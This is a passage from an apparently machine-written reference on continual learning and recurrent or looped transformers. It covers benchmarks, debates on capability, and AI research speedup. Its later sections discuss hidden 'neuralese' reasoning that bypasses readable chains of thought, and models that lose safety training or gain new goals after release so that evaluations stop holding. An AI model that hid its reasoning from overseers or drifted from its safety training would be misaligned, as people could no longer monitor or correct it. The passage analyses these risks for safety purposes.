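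Huang and colleagues then compared two ways of adding computation to these models. One doubles the number of layers. The other inserts a hidden "thought" step after each token, which runs through the existing layers again and passes its result on. The table shows results for models with 20 layers before any doubling. Loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The other columns are relative to an ordinary 20-layer transformer.

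| Model | Weights | Time to generate text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.788 |
| Ordinary, twice the layers | 1.94 | 2.0 | 0.767 |
| Looped twice | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.774 |
| Vector passed on | 1.05 | 1.1 | 0.762 |
| Vector passed on, twice the layers | 2.04 | 2.2 | 0.741 |
| Vector passed on, one thought step | 1.05 | 2.3 | 0.742 |

One thought step gave nearly the same loss as doubling the layers, with about half as many weights. Averaged over this size and a 16-layer version, the thought step recovered 89 per cent of the gain from doubling. Another version of the abstract, which Shen et al. (2026) posted on Microsoft's website, gives 67 and 81 per cent for the two sizes, so the exact figure is uncertain.

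The models in the table did not all use the same amount of computation in training. When Huang and colleagues matched it, an ordinary transformer with twice the layers scored 0.717, slightly better than the thought-step model's 0.718, though it had also seen about twice as much new text. The model with two loops scored 0.729. Passing a vector along the text therefore looks like a better use of computation than looping, at least for models of around a billion weights. However, the thought-step model did worse than a model of the same recurrent design with twice the layers, and the gap grew from 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte as training grew longer.

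### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is a looped transformer with a design similar to Huginn's. According to the report, OpenAI was limiting looping to keep the model's chain of thought readable. If the report is right, Astra is recurrent in depth but, unlike Coconut, does not feed a hidden state back in as the next input.

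Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that Astra's opaque serial depth was not much greater than GPT-4's, and within a factor of two. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computing steps a model can take without writing readable text. Several other OpenAI researchers soon made similar statements. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), published on 9 September after the model's release, still referred to "architecture rumors".

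OpenAI does not appear to have published Astra's number of layers or loops since then, and its statements about depth aren't enough to work them out. An effective depth of 120, for example, could come from 60 layers that all run twice, or from 20 layers that run once and five that run 20 times. The difference matters to the safety dispute over Astra because a model trained to use many loops would be easier to run at greater depth later.

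## How the two problems are specified and solutions checked

In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) trained networks on handwritten digits, two digits at a time. Elastic weight consolidation scored 99 per cent on one test of forgetting and 21 per cent on another. The tests used the same pictures but differed in the information that came with each picture and in the question the network had to answer.

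### Image tasks and the three scenarios

Most tests of forgetting turn an existing image collection into a series of tasks. Permuted MNIST, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to test elastic weight consolidation, scrambles the images of digits and includes all ten digits in every task. Split MNIST leaves the images intact and divides the digits into five tasks of two, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Split CIFAR-100 divides photographs in the same way, often into ten tasks of ten categories.

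Permuted MNIST is easy to make and can include as many tasks as researchers like. But pictures scrambled in different ways have little in common, so the tasks probably interfere less than natural ones would. According to van de Ven and colleagues, researchers now seldom use the benchmark because they consider it too artificial.

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental learning, three problems that the same series of tasks can pose. Suppose a network has learned all five pairs of digits and receives a picture of a 2. In task-incremental learning, the picture comes with a task label, so the network only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, there is no task label, but the network only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair, which here means even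 or odd. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all ten digits.

The table gives accuracy on split MNIST in per cent, from the 2022 comparison.

| Method | Task | Domain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Plain training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay, 100 stored pictures per digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
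| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Plain training scores 19.9 per cent in the last column because the network recognises the two digits it learned last and almost nothing else. Elastic weight consolidation hardly improves on this. It helps the network keep telling 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, but the network never has to tell 1 from 2 during training. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is why penalties fail here. Replay puts old and new digits in the same batch, so the network can learn to tell them apart.

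If task labels are always available, a developer can avoid forgetting by training a separate small network for each task. This makes the test so easy that methods should be compared with separate networks rather than with plain training. On split CIFAR-100 with labels, elastic weight consolidation scored 76.3 per cent, compared with 61.4 for plain training and 76.8 for separate networks with the same total number of weights.

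A request to a language model has no task label, but the task is often clear from the request's form. A benchmark that teaches translation, then arithmetic, then Verilog is therefore closer to the task-incremental scenario than it looks. All these experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next. The 2022 paper extends its definitions to data that change gradually or return to old tasks, but it doesn't test such cases.

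### The accuracy table

To score a method, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on every task each time it finishes training on one. The results form a table with a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. In this invented example with three tasks, an untrained network would score 0.10 on each.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
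| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Task 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

(0.55 + 0.80 + 0.93) / 3 = 0.76

Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal, which holds each task's score when the network had just learned it. It leaves out the last task, since no training follows it:

((0.55 − 0.95) + (0.80 − 0.94)) / 2 = −0.27

Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps with a task the network has yet to learn, using the scores just above the diagonal. Here it is ((0.14 − 0.10) + (0.16 − 0.10)) / 2 = 0.05.

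A network that learns the first task and then refuses to change would end with scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.10. Its backward transfer is 0, so by that measure it doesn't forget, but its average accuracy is only 0.38. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) therefore also reports learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal, which is 0.94 in the first example and 0.38 for the network that refuses to learn. For T tasks, the three scores are related by

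average accuracy = learning accuracy + backward transfer × (T − 1)/T

In the example this is 0.94 − 0.18 = 0.76, so forgetting cost the network 18 points of its final average.

The formula also helps in interpreting published results. On Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 20 tasks with rotated digits, plain training had a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass through each task's data and −0.40 after five. The formula gives a learning accuracy of about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five, so the network trained for one pass forgot less partly because it had learned less. In the same test, separate networks had a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 0.56 after one pass, compared with 0.83 for a single network trained on shuffled data.

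Backward transfer is also an average over tasks. A gain of 20 points on one old task and a loss of 20 on another cancel out, so a score of zero does not rule out a large loss on a task that someone relies on.

### How tests have misled

In *GDumb* (2020), Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested a method that makes no attempt to learn continually. It stores a limited number of examples, balanced across the categories as far as possible. It trains a network only when someone needs an answer, starting from scratch each time and using only the stored examples.

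With 1,000 stored images from CIFAR-10, GDumb scored 61 per cent, while the best specialised method in the comparison scored 49. On split MNIST with task labels, it matched or slightly beat every method it was compared with. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, it averaged 45 per cent, while BiC, which combines replay with distillation, averaged 64. Dividing the same photographs differently reversed the ranking. When the network started with 50 of the categories and learned the others one at a time, GDumb scored 58 per cent and BiC 47.

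GDumb is impractical because it discards most of its data and has to retrain from scratch whenever the sample changes. But if a specialised method with the same storage scores lower, it has gained nothing from the examples it saw and didn't keep. In 2024 Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues reported a similar weakness in specialised methods. They passed images through a fixed random transformation and trained a simple linear classifier on the result. This worked better than the representations that existing deep networks had learned from a stream of data.

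Another flaw is that researchers usually tune a method's settings, such as λ in elastic weight consolidation, on the same sequence of tasks they use to report results. They run the whole sequence many times and keep the settings that work best, whereas a system that learns during use goes through the sequence only once. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, a 2021 survey, warned that results tuned in this way may be too good to reproduce in real applications.

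Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested this by choosing the settings on one set of image categories and applying them to a different set. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings with five orders of the categories each, a total of 150 complete runs before the real test. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods fell short of their published performance, the newest most clearly. Cha and Cho also list many studies that tuned settings directly on the test data.

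Comparisons often leave out computing time as well. Gradient episodic memory uses each new example only once, so researchers class it as a method for fast streams of data. In timings that Prabhu and colleagues cite, it took 5,238 seconds, compared with 250 for elastic weight consolidation and 105 for plain training. GDumb needed 60 seconds on a slower chip. On the rotated digits, gradient episodic memory was slightly faster than elastic weight consolidation, so one timing is not enough to show which method is faster in general.

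Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report on an October 2025 seminar, call for new benchmarks with realistic limits on computation. Kanan argued there that researchers should maximise the competence a model retains, and the help it gets with new tasks, per unit of computation, rather than aim to minimise forgetting. That makes sense for a company that can retrain its model when it loses a skill, but a hospital that depends on one particular skill would still want to know whether an update had damaged that skill.

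### Tests for language models and agents

A supposedly new task may have appeared in a language model's pretraining data, and then a high score on it is no evidence of learning. Invented events, like those in the Synapse tests, avoid this problem. A model also can't answer questions about the consequences of these events just by repeating a memorised sentence.

Old skills are harder to test because a language model has so many. Kanan and colleagues list ways of measuring forgetting with less computation as an open need, since a full evaluation after every update would take too much. A small test can easily miss a loss of one percentage point, because the sampling error is about two points when a model gets 70 per cent of 500 questions right. Twenty such losses would bring the score down to 50 per cent. Comparing the answers question by question, as Harmon does, makes small losses easier to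 detect.

For agents, the main difficulty is separating what the model has learned from what it could already do. *Continual Learning Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, uses tasks with hidden regularities that a system can discover only if it carries information from one task to the next. It reports a gain score as well as plain performance. For example, an agent that improves from 50 to 65 per cent when it can remember earlier tasks has learned more than one that improves from 80 to 82, even though the latter is more capable.

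The benchmark's main result resembles GDumb's. Agents that simply kept their earlier work in the context did better than agents with systems built to manage memory. Many agents also inferred too much from their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned.

The choice and order of tasks matter too. If the tasks in a series have nothing in common, an agent can't use what it learned from earlier ones, and if they are nearly identical, it can copy its last answer. *AgentCL*, from June 2026, criticises recent benchmarks for using series of tasks with little analysis of how the tasks relate. *ContinualSkillBench*, published two months later, covers five fields, each with 100 linked subtasks arranged from easy to hard. Working through them in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and field. Because the tasks get harder, an agent's score can fall even while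 it is learning, so it should be compared with the agent's score on the same tasks done separately.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper on the website cl-eval, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the new information goes:

- At the in-context level, it stays in the context and is gone when the session ends.
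- At the storage-based level, the system writes it to an external store, such as a chatbot's notes or an agent's skill files, and can read it in later sessions.
- At the parameter-based level, the system's own weights or other internal settings change.

A system can combine the levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by a user and new versions that a developer releases, so it isn't clear whether Cursor's frequent updates to Composer would qualify.

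A test at release measures any of these systems only as it was at the start, and this affects safety testing too. Two copies that work for different users can become quite different. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to put copies through long simulated histories with realistic and sometimes hostile users. At intervals, they would switch learning off and measure what each copy can do and tends to do. They would then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a copy in real use will change.

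This may not work because small differences between two histories could grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulated histories might never reach. One example is enough to show that a system has either problem, but showing that it has neither is much harder. The paper reports no experiments, so it is an open question how often real systems behave like this.

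### Tests for recurrent networks

The oldest tests of recurrent networks use artificial sequences in which the researcher knows exactly what the network has to remember. In the copying task, the network reads ten random symbols from an alphabet of eight, then a long run of blanks, then a signal to repeat the symbols. In the adding task, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used to test the LSTM, the network reads a long list of random numbers in which two are marked, then has to give the sum of those two.

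On either task, a network has learned something only if it does better than a network that remembers nothing. With 1,000 steps between the symbols and their repetition, a copying sequence has 1,020 outputs, and only the last ten are symbols. A network that outputs blanks for the first 1,010 and guesses the last ten gets 99.1 per cent of its outputs right, with an average loss of 0.02. In the adding task with numbers between 0 and 1, a network that always answers 1 has a mean squared error of 0.167.

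Copying is also easier than it looks. Because the symbols always arrive at the same positions, a layer can pass the test by delaying its input by a fixed number of steps, regardless of what the input contains. In selective copying, which Gu and Dao used to compare Mamba with earlier designs, the symbols are scattered among irrelevant ones, so a layer has to filter its input by content.

In a copying test, the amount of information matters as much as the length of the gap over which the network must remember it. Ten symbols from an alphabet of eight contain 30 bits, which even a small state can hold, while 300 symbols contain 900 bits. Every recurrent network with a fixed-size state fails once the message is long enough, so a good test lengthens the message and the gap separately.

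The Long Range Arena, released by Google researchers in 2020, was meant to be closer to real use. Its inputs have roughly 1,000 to 16,000 items. In one task, a model reads film reviews one character at a time and classifies them. In another, it reads an image pixel by pixel and decides whether a dashed line joins two points. S4 became known largely for its results on these tasks, where ordinary transformers did poorly. In 2023, however, Amos, Berant and Gupta found that most of the gap came from training every model from random weights. When they first pretrained the models on each task's own inputs, ordinary transformers came close to S4.

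Even when the input is long, a short part of it may be enough to find the answer. For example, a few words anywhere in a film review may reveal the verdict. If a model given only short pieces of the input scores nearly as well as one given all of it, the task is a poor test of long memory. Ordinary text has the same weakness as a test. Pascanu and colleagues found that better long-range training barely improved their predictions of the next character. Searching for a hidden number in a long document does require distant information, but only one item.

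State-tracking tasks, such as parity or the series of swaps, require a network to keep updating what it stores. Parity is a useful test of newer designs because many linear recurrences fail it. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on parity but less than 1 per cent on the arrangement of five people, which has 120 possibilities, so raw scores on the two tasks aren't comparable. The model also has to answer without a chain of thought, which would let it write down each intermediate state.

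A network can pass such a task at one length without having learned the rule, so researchers also test it on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Grazzi and colleagues, for example, trained on inputs of up to 40 steps and tested on inputs of up to 256. Small errors matter much more on longer inputs. A network that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes 40 steps correctly in 67 per cent of cases and 256 steps in only 8 per cent. To complete 256 steps correctly nine times out of ten, it has to get about 99.96 per cent of steps right.

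Success on these tasks doesn't show that a design is worth using in a large model. To show that, the design has to perform as well as a good transformer on ordinary language with the same resources, and the result can depend on which resource is held equal. The comparison that favoured Loopie, for example, held training time equal but not the number of arithmetic operations.

### What would count as success

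Researchers working on AI agents proposed in 2026 that an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, context, stored notes, tools or surrounding software. A coding agent that edits its own instruction file already meets this definition. The researchers therefore treat the quality of learning as a matter of degree, judged by how much experience the agent needs, how useful and lasting the lessons are, and whether existing abilities survive.

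This definition is sensible for anyone who wants to know what an agent can do, but it includes systems that avoid forgetting by never changing their weights. Such systems may be very useful without solving the original problem. Requiring no forgetting at all would be too strict, since people also lose skills they don't use.

For recurrence, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a criterion for telling today's reasoning models from ones that reason mainly in hidden states, which is nicknamed "neuralese." Under this criterion, as reported in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, today's models use at least a million serial operations to produce an answer, and no path of more than 100,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, runs without passing through text or something else that people can understand. The essay lowers the 100,000 limit to 10,000 because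 the original is already so far beyond current models.

By the essay's count, each layer takes five serial operations, so one pass through a 94-layer Qwen3 model takes 470. Huginn with 32 loops takes about 660, so looping alone stays far below both limits. The earlier 16-layer model that passes its final vector forward adds 80 operations to the same chain with every token, so it would reach 10,000 after 125 tokens and 100,000 after 1,250.

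Serial steps are hard to count in linear recurrent layers. Their state also passes from token to token without becoming text, and it is updated once for each of 262,144 tokens. But a parallel scan can combine those updates in 18 rounds, so counting each one as a serial step seems wrong. A fair count would probably use the shortest chain of steps that could produce the same result.

Roger's criterion also doesn't measure whether the hidden steps are useful, so a model could exceed the limit and still reason badly. A recurrent network could solve the old training problems while staying well below the limit.

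### A checklist for claimed solutions

The two lists below are this reference's own synthesis and not a published standard. A claim to have solved catastrophic forgetting should meet these conditions:

- The system gets a task label only if it would have one in real use.
- The results include every task's score before training, just after it and at the end, and the final average is close to that of joint training.
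- With the same memory and computation, the method beats separate networks (where labels are available), plain replay and retraining from a stored sample. For a language model, it also beats a frozen copy with the same information in its context.
- The developers chose the settings on a different sequence of tasks, and the result holds for several task orders.
- The new material can't have been in the pretraining data, and the test requires the model to use it as well as repeat it.
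- Performance holds up over at least dozens of updates, including on old skills that the method had no special instructions or examples to protect, and the model still learns the last task about as fast as the first.
- Another group has repeated the result on a model of the size people actually use.

A claim to have solved the training of recurrent networks should meet these:

- The network clearly beats one without memory, and the report gives both the distance and the amount of information it can handle.
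- It tracks changing states without writing intermediate steps, on inputs several times longer than those in training.
- It does so in nearly every training run, and the report includes the runs that failed.
- Training stays stable as the model grows, without new adjustments at each size.
- It matches or beats a well-tuned transformer on ordinary language for the same training time and the same amount of arithmetic, and the comparison includes the time to generate text.
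- If the claim concerns hidden reasoning, the report gives the longest chain of steps without readable text and shows that performance falls when the chain is shorter.

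## How far the two problems limit AI capability

No published system appears to meet all the conditions on either list, yet AI models have kept improving quickly, so the two problems don't block progress altogether. They may still slow it down or prevent models from doing certain kinds of work, and people who follow the field disagree about how much.

### Why a frozen model may make a poor employee

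*Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), makes the best-known argument that the lack of continual learning seriously limits AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts, picking clips and drafting essays. He rated their work 5 out of 10, but his main complaint was that the models didn't get better with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things for themselves.

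Patel claims that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they improve as they go. How much a model's inability to improve matters depends on how well it does the job at the start. Suppose a new editor does 40 per cent of the work well and gains 5 percentage points a month, up to 90 per cent. A frozen model that does 70 per cent well is better for the first six months and worse after that, while one that does 95 per cent well is always better. Frozen weights therefore matter most in jobs that depend on one company's habits and tastes, because pretraining text contains little about them. *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have* makes the same distinction between fields with plenty of data, such as mathematics and programming, and the peculiarities of a particular job or boss.

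His next premise is that models don't improve in this way, which is true of their weights. Within a session, however, a model did pick up his style, and its suggestions improved after he rewrote its bad paragraphs. None of this carried over to the next session.

Patel also argues that written instructions can't make up for this. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from them. The comparison is a little unfair, since much office work is text and people learn a good deal of it from manuals. His experience with the coding agent Claude Code is better evidence. The agent can replace the record of a long session with a summary, and after doing so it often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would fix any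 one such case, but the agent has to predict which reasons will matter later.

The last premise is that no fix is in sight. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. According to Transformer, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that AI's inability to learn this way was a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. None of the methods described earlier had come close to Patel's standard by November 2026, so Douglas was probably too optimistic.

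Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks models stuck at roughly their current level would still transform the world. The two views differ less than they seem to, because losing even a fifth of office jobs would be a transformation.

In December 2025, AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces Patel's argument that either models will soon learn such skills on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not close. Patel's argument leaves out a third possibility, that a company could train a model specifically to be very good at AI research and, even with its weights then fixed,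 the model could help work out how to learn on the job.

### Karpathy and Byrnes

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the remaining problems were tractable but difficult in an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose title put AGI a decade away. He expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models, and the publication Transformer quotes him as saying that continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away. He sees continual learning as one of several gaps. If he is right, closing it would make models more useful but would bring AGI forward by much less than ten years.

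Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that models may be unable to make open-ended scientific progress over long periods without updating their weights. Scientific concepts build on one another, and a researcher who has fully absorbed one idea can use it without effort to reach the next. A model with fixed weights has to keep every new concept in its context and work from the description there. A model trained only on text from before 1900, with a modern physics course in its context, might pass an exam, but most people would expect better research from a model trained on modern physics.

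The Synapse experiments give Byrnes's argument some support, since models reasoned poorly about the consequences of facts they had only in their context. But those models were small, and larger ones may reason better from context. Many research projects need only a few new concepts, and the next model can learn from whatever the last one published. The argument is therefore most convincing for a system that has to work for years without retraining.

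### Text as a narrow channel

The main argument that missing recurrence limits AI is that a chain of thought passes too little information from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A hidden vector of 12,288 numbers, as in GPT-3, takes up about 197,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A model that reasons in text therefore seems to fit each thought into a token with about 1/12,000 of the vector's capacity.

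The comparison exaggerates the loss, because most of those bits are redundant or irrelevant to the next step. More importantly, attention lets later steps use the hidden vectors of earlier tokens as well as the token itself. But a result from the last layers can reach the first layers at the next step only through a token. A chain of thought therefore limits how many hidden steps can build on one another more than it limits how much the model can remember.

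So far there is little public evidence that the narrow channel is what limits large models. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model with a hidden thought step did no better than a deeper ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of computation.

### Progress without a solution

Frozen models have improved very fast. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In March 2026, METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The time horizon had doubled four times in about 13 months. The endpoints are not exact, because METR corrected its method in between, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per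 cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models must change their weights during use to handle long tasks. It is weaker evidence against Patel's view, because the model gets its instructions at the start of each task and doesn't have to remember the previous task. A high score is therefore little evidence of how well the model would do after six months in the same job.

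Companies also replace their models often. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In the editor example, if a frozen model started at 70 and each of three replacements in a year added 8 points, the score would reach 94 by the end of the year, above the editor's ceiling. A new model brings better general skills and more recent knowledge, but it won't have information about one customer's preferences unless the developer trained it on that customer's data or the system kept notes.

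Lampinen expects a great deal from continual learning, but says in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that it is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but models have recently appeared to reach new insights. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further and expects scaling existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without separate work on continual learning. Lampinen's point is easier to accept. It is also compatible with Patel's, because continual learning could greatly reduce the resources needed to reach many goals even if no single goal requires it.

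### Faster research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether frozen models can speed up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

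The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes how much the result depends on the method.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
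| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

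METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. By that guess, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20 per cent without AI. Employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, where they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

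The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it may overstate progress on other tasks. The early growth rate may also have been unusually low. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret the data.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in his personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional, reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were sceptical. They objected to the lack of empirical rigour, which Ball largely blames on the redactions, and noted that spending on computing had grown even faster than capability. Ball adds that ruling out training compute doesn't account for inference compute,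 which AI companies use to run models that write code, design experiments and generate data. That objection seems fair. If the speedup depends on buying ever more inference, it is still real, but money could limit how long it lasts.

The study gives some support to both sides of the argument about continual learning. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it is not confident about this. That counts against the view that forgetting or missing recurrence is about to halt progress. But METR also heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing fully autonomously. Patel would expect this from models that do subtasks well but can't get better at a job as they do it. There were some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

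The public version doesn't attribute the acceleration to solving either problem. But so much of the evidence is missing that nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that its newest internal models learn in some new way.

### What growth without a solution leaves open

Rapid progress in AI shows that the two problems don't stop it, but doesn't show how much they slow it. Suppose AI research now runs at twice its old pace, and would run at three times its old pace if models could learn on the job. Someone measuring progress would see that the pace had doubled, but couldn't infer how much faster it would be without the two problems.

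Comparing progress across kinds of work is somewhat more informative. If the inability to learn on the job is an important limit, models should trail experienced people most in work that depends on local knowledge, and hardly at all in mathematics. Time horizons and Anthropic's index mostly measure clearly specified tasks, so they leave out the work where Patel expects models to do worst.

Direct comparisons would be better evidence still, and some exist for recurrence. When looped and ordinary transformers used equal computation, looping helped only some small models, and the gains were far too small to suggest that ordinary transformers lack something essential. However, none of the experiments used models close in size to the largest ones.

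Synapse is again the closest comparison for learning in the weights. It beat the methods that put the facts in the prompt, but not at equal cost, and the trained models lost some of their general ability.

No one seems to have tested the same agent in the same job for several months, with one copy learning in its weights and the other keeping notes, at equal cost. Without such a test, estimates like Patel's, which dates from mid-2025, rest largely on experience with particular tools. The size of the benefit from continual learning would also depend on how efficiently a model learns. A model that needs thousands of attempts to learn what a person picks up from one remark could learn continually and still improve slowly on the job.

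### Faster progress and less time to prepare

If a solution did speed up capability, it would leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Suppose a dangerous ability is four years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025, or two years away at twice that pace. If a solution raised the doubled pace by a quarter, to 2.5 times the original, the ability would arrive in 1.6 years, about five months sooner.

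The effect could be larger if many copies of a model pooled what they learned. Ten thousand copies each working for a month would together gain more than 800 years of experience. For this reason, Patel wrote in his 2025 essay that a model that learns on the job might quickly become a superintelligence without any advance in algorithms. But a developer would have to merge all those lessons into one set of weights without them overwriting each other, which is the problem of catastrophic forgetting on a very large scale.

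Patel has since become more doubtful about a sudden jump. In a later essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expects companies to release partial versions first and thinks human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years. He compares it to in-context learning, which became famous with GPT-3 but was still imperfect. On this view, there would be time to respond, and no single discovery would put one company far ahead.

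Some people respond to the worry about speed by saying that several groups would find a solution anyway. They are partly right, because Google, Cursor and many university groups are working on continual learning, and two teams in the same month reported models that edit weights. If a rival would have published the same method six months later, publishing it now brings it forward by six months at most. But six months could be a large part of the time left, and many such small advances add up. The rival's discovery is also not inevitable. In the comments on *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have*, one reader objects to treating hidden reasoning as inevitable when AI companies could agree not to build it.

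Safety research would gain too. Ball points out that every leading company's safety plan relies on capable AI to monitor agents, defend computer systems and study how models work. A model that learned from months of investigating other models might be much better at such work than one that starts afresh each day. But METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and it is often hard to specify what counts as making a model safe. Safety research may therefore speed up less than capability research. Laws, audits and international agreements also take months or years, and faster research does little to speed them up.

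Preparation also depends on knowing how fast AI research is moving. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of that report was just below a twofold speedup, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was more than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

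Anyone who solves either problem will have to decide how much to publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, and he accepted that omitting them makes METR's work harder to check. Both reasons favour secrecy, so it is difficult to tell how much each counted. Secrecy delays others only until they find the method themselves, and meanwhile outside researchers can't study its dangers. A developer could publish what a new system can do, how it fails and how to test it, but withhold the training method. That would give outsiders much of what they need to prepare while helping competitors less, although the news that a method works is itself a useful hint.

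## What learning after release would change in AI risk

Better continual learning could speed up AI progress, but it would also make models less predictable. A model that keeps changing after release can lose its safety training or pick up new goals, and the tests it passed before release become less reliable predictors of its behavior over time.

### Why safety work assumes a frozen model

Developers do much of their safety work near the end of training. They teach the model to refuse harmful requests, test it, and then freeze it. No later training overwrites the safety training, and the model people use is the one that passed the tests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay by Subramani and co-authors, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning would remove it.

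Chan pointed out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk from February 2026, that two standard practices depend on this advantage. Developers publish a model card with each major release, but the card's test results describe the model only as it was at release. They also shape a model's behaviour with a long round of reinforcement learning, which costs too much to repeat after every small update.

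The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to illustrate the problem. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, has little ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

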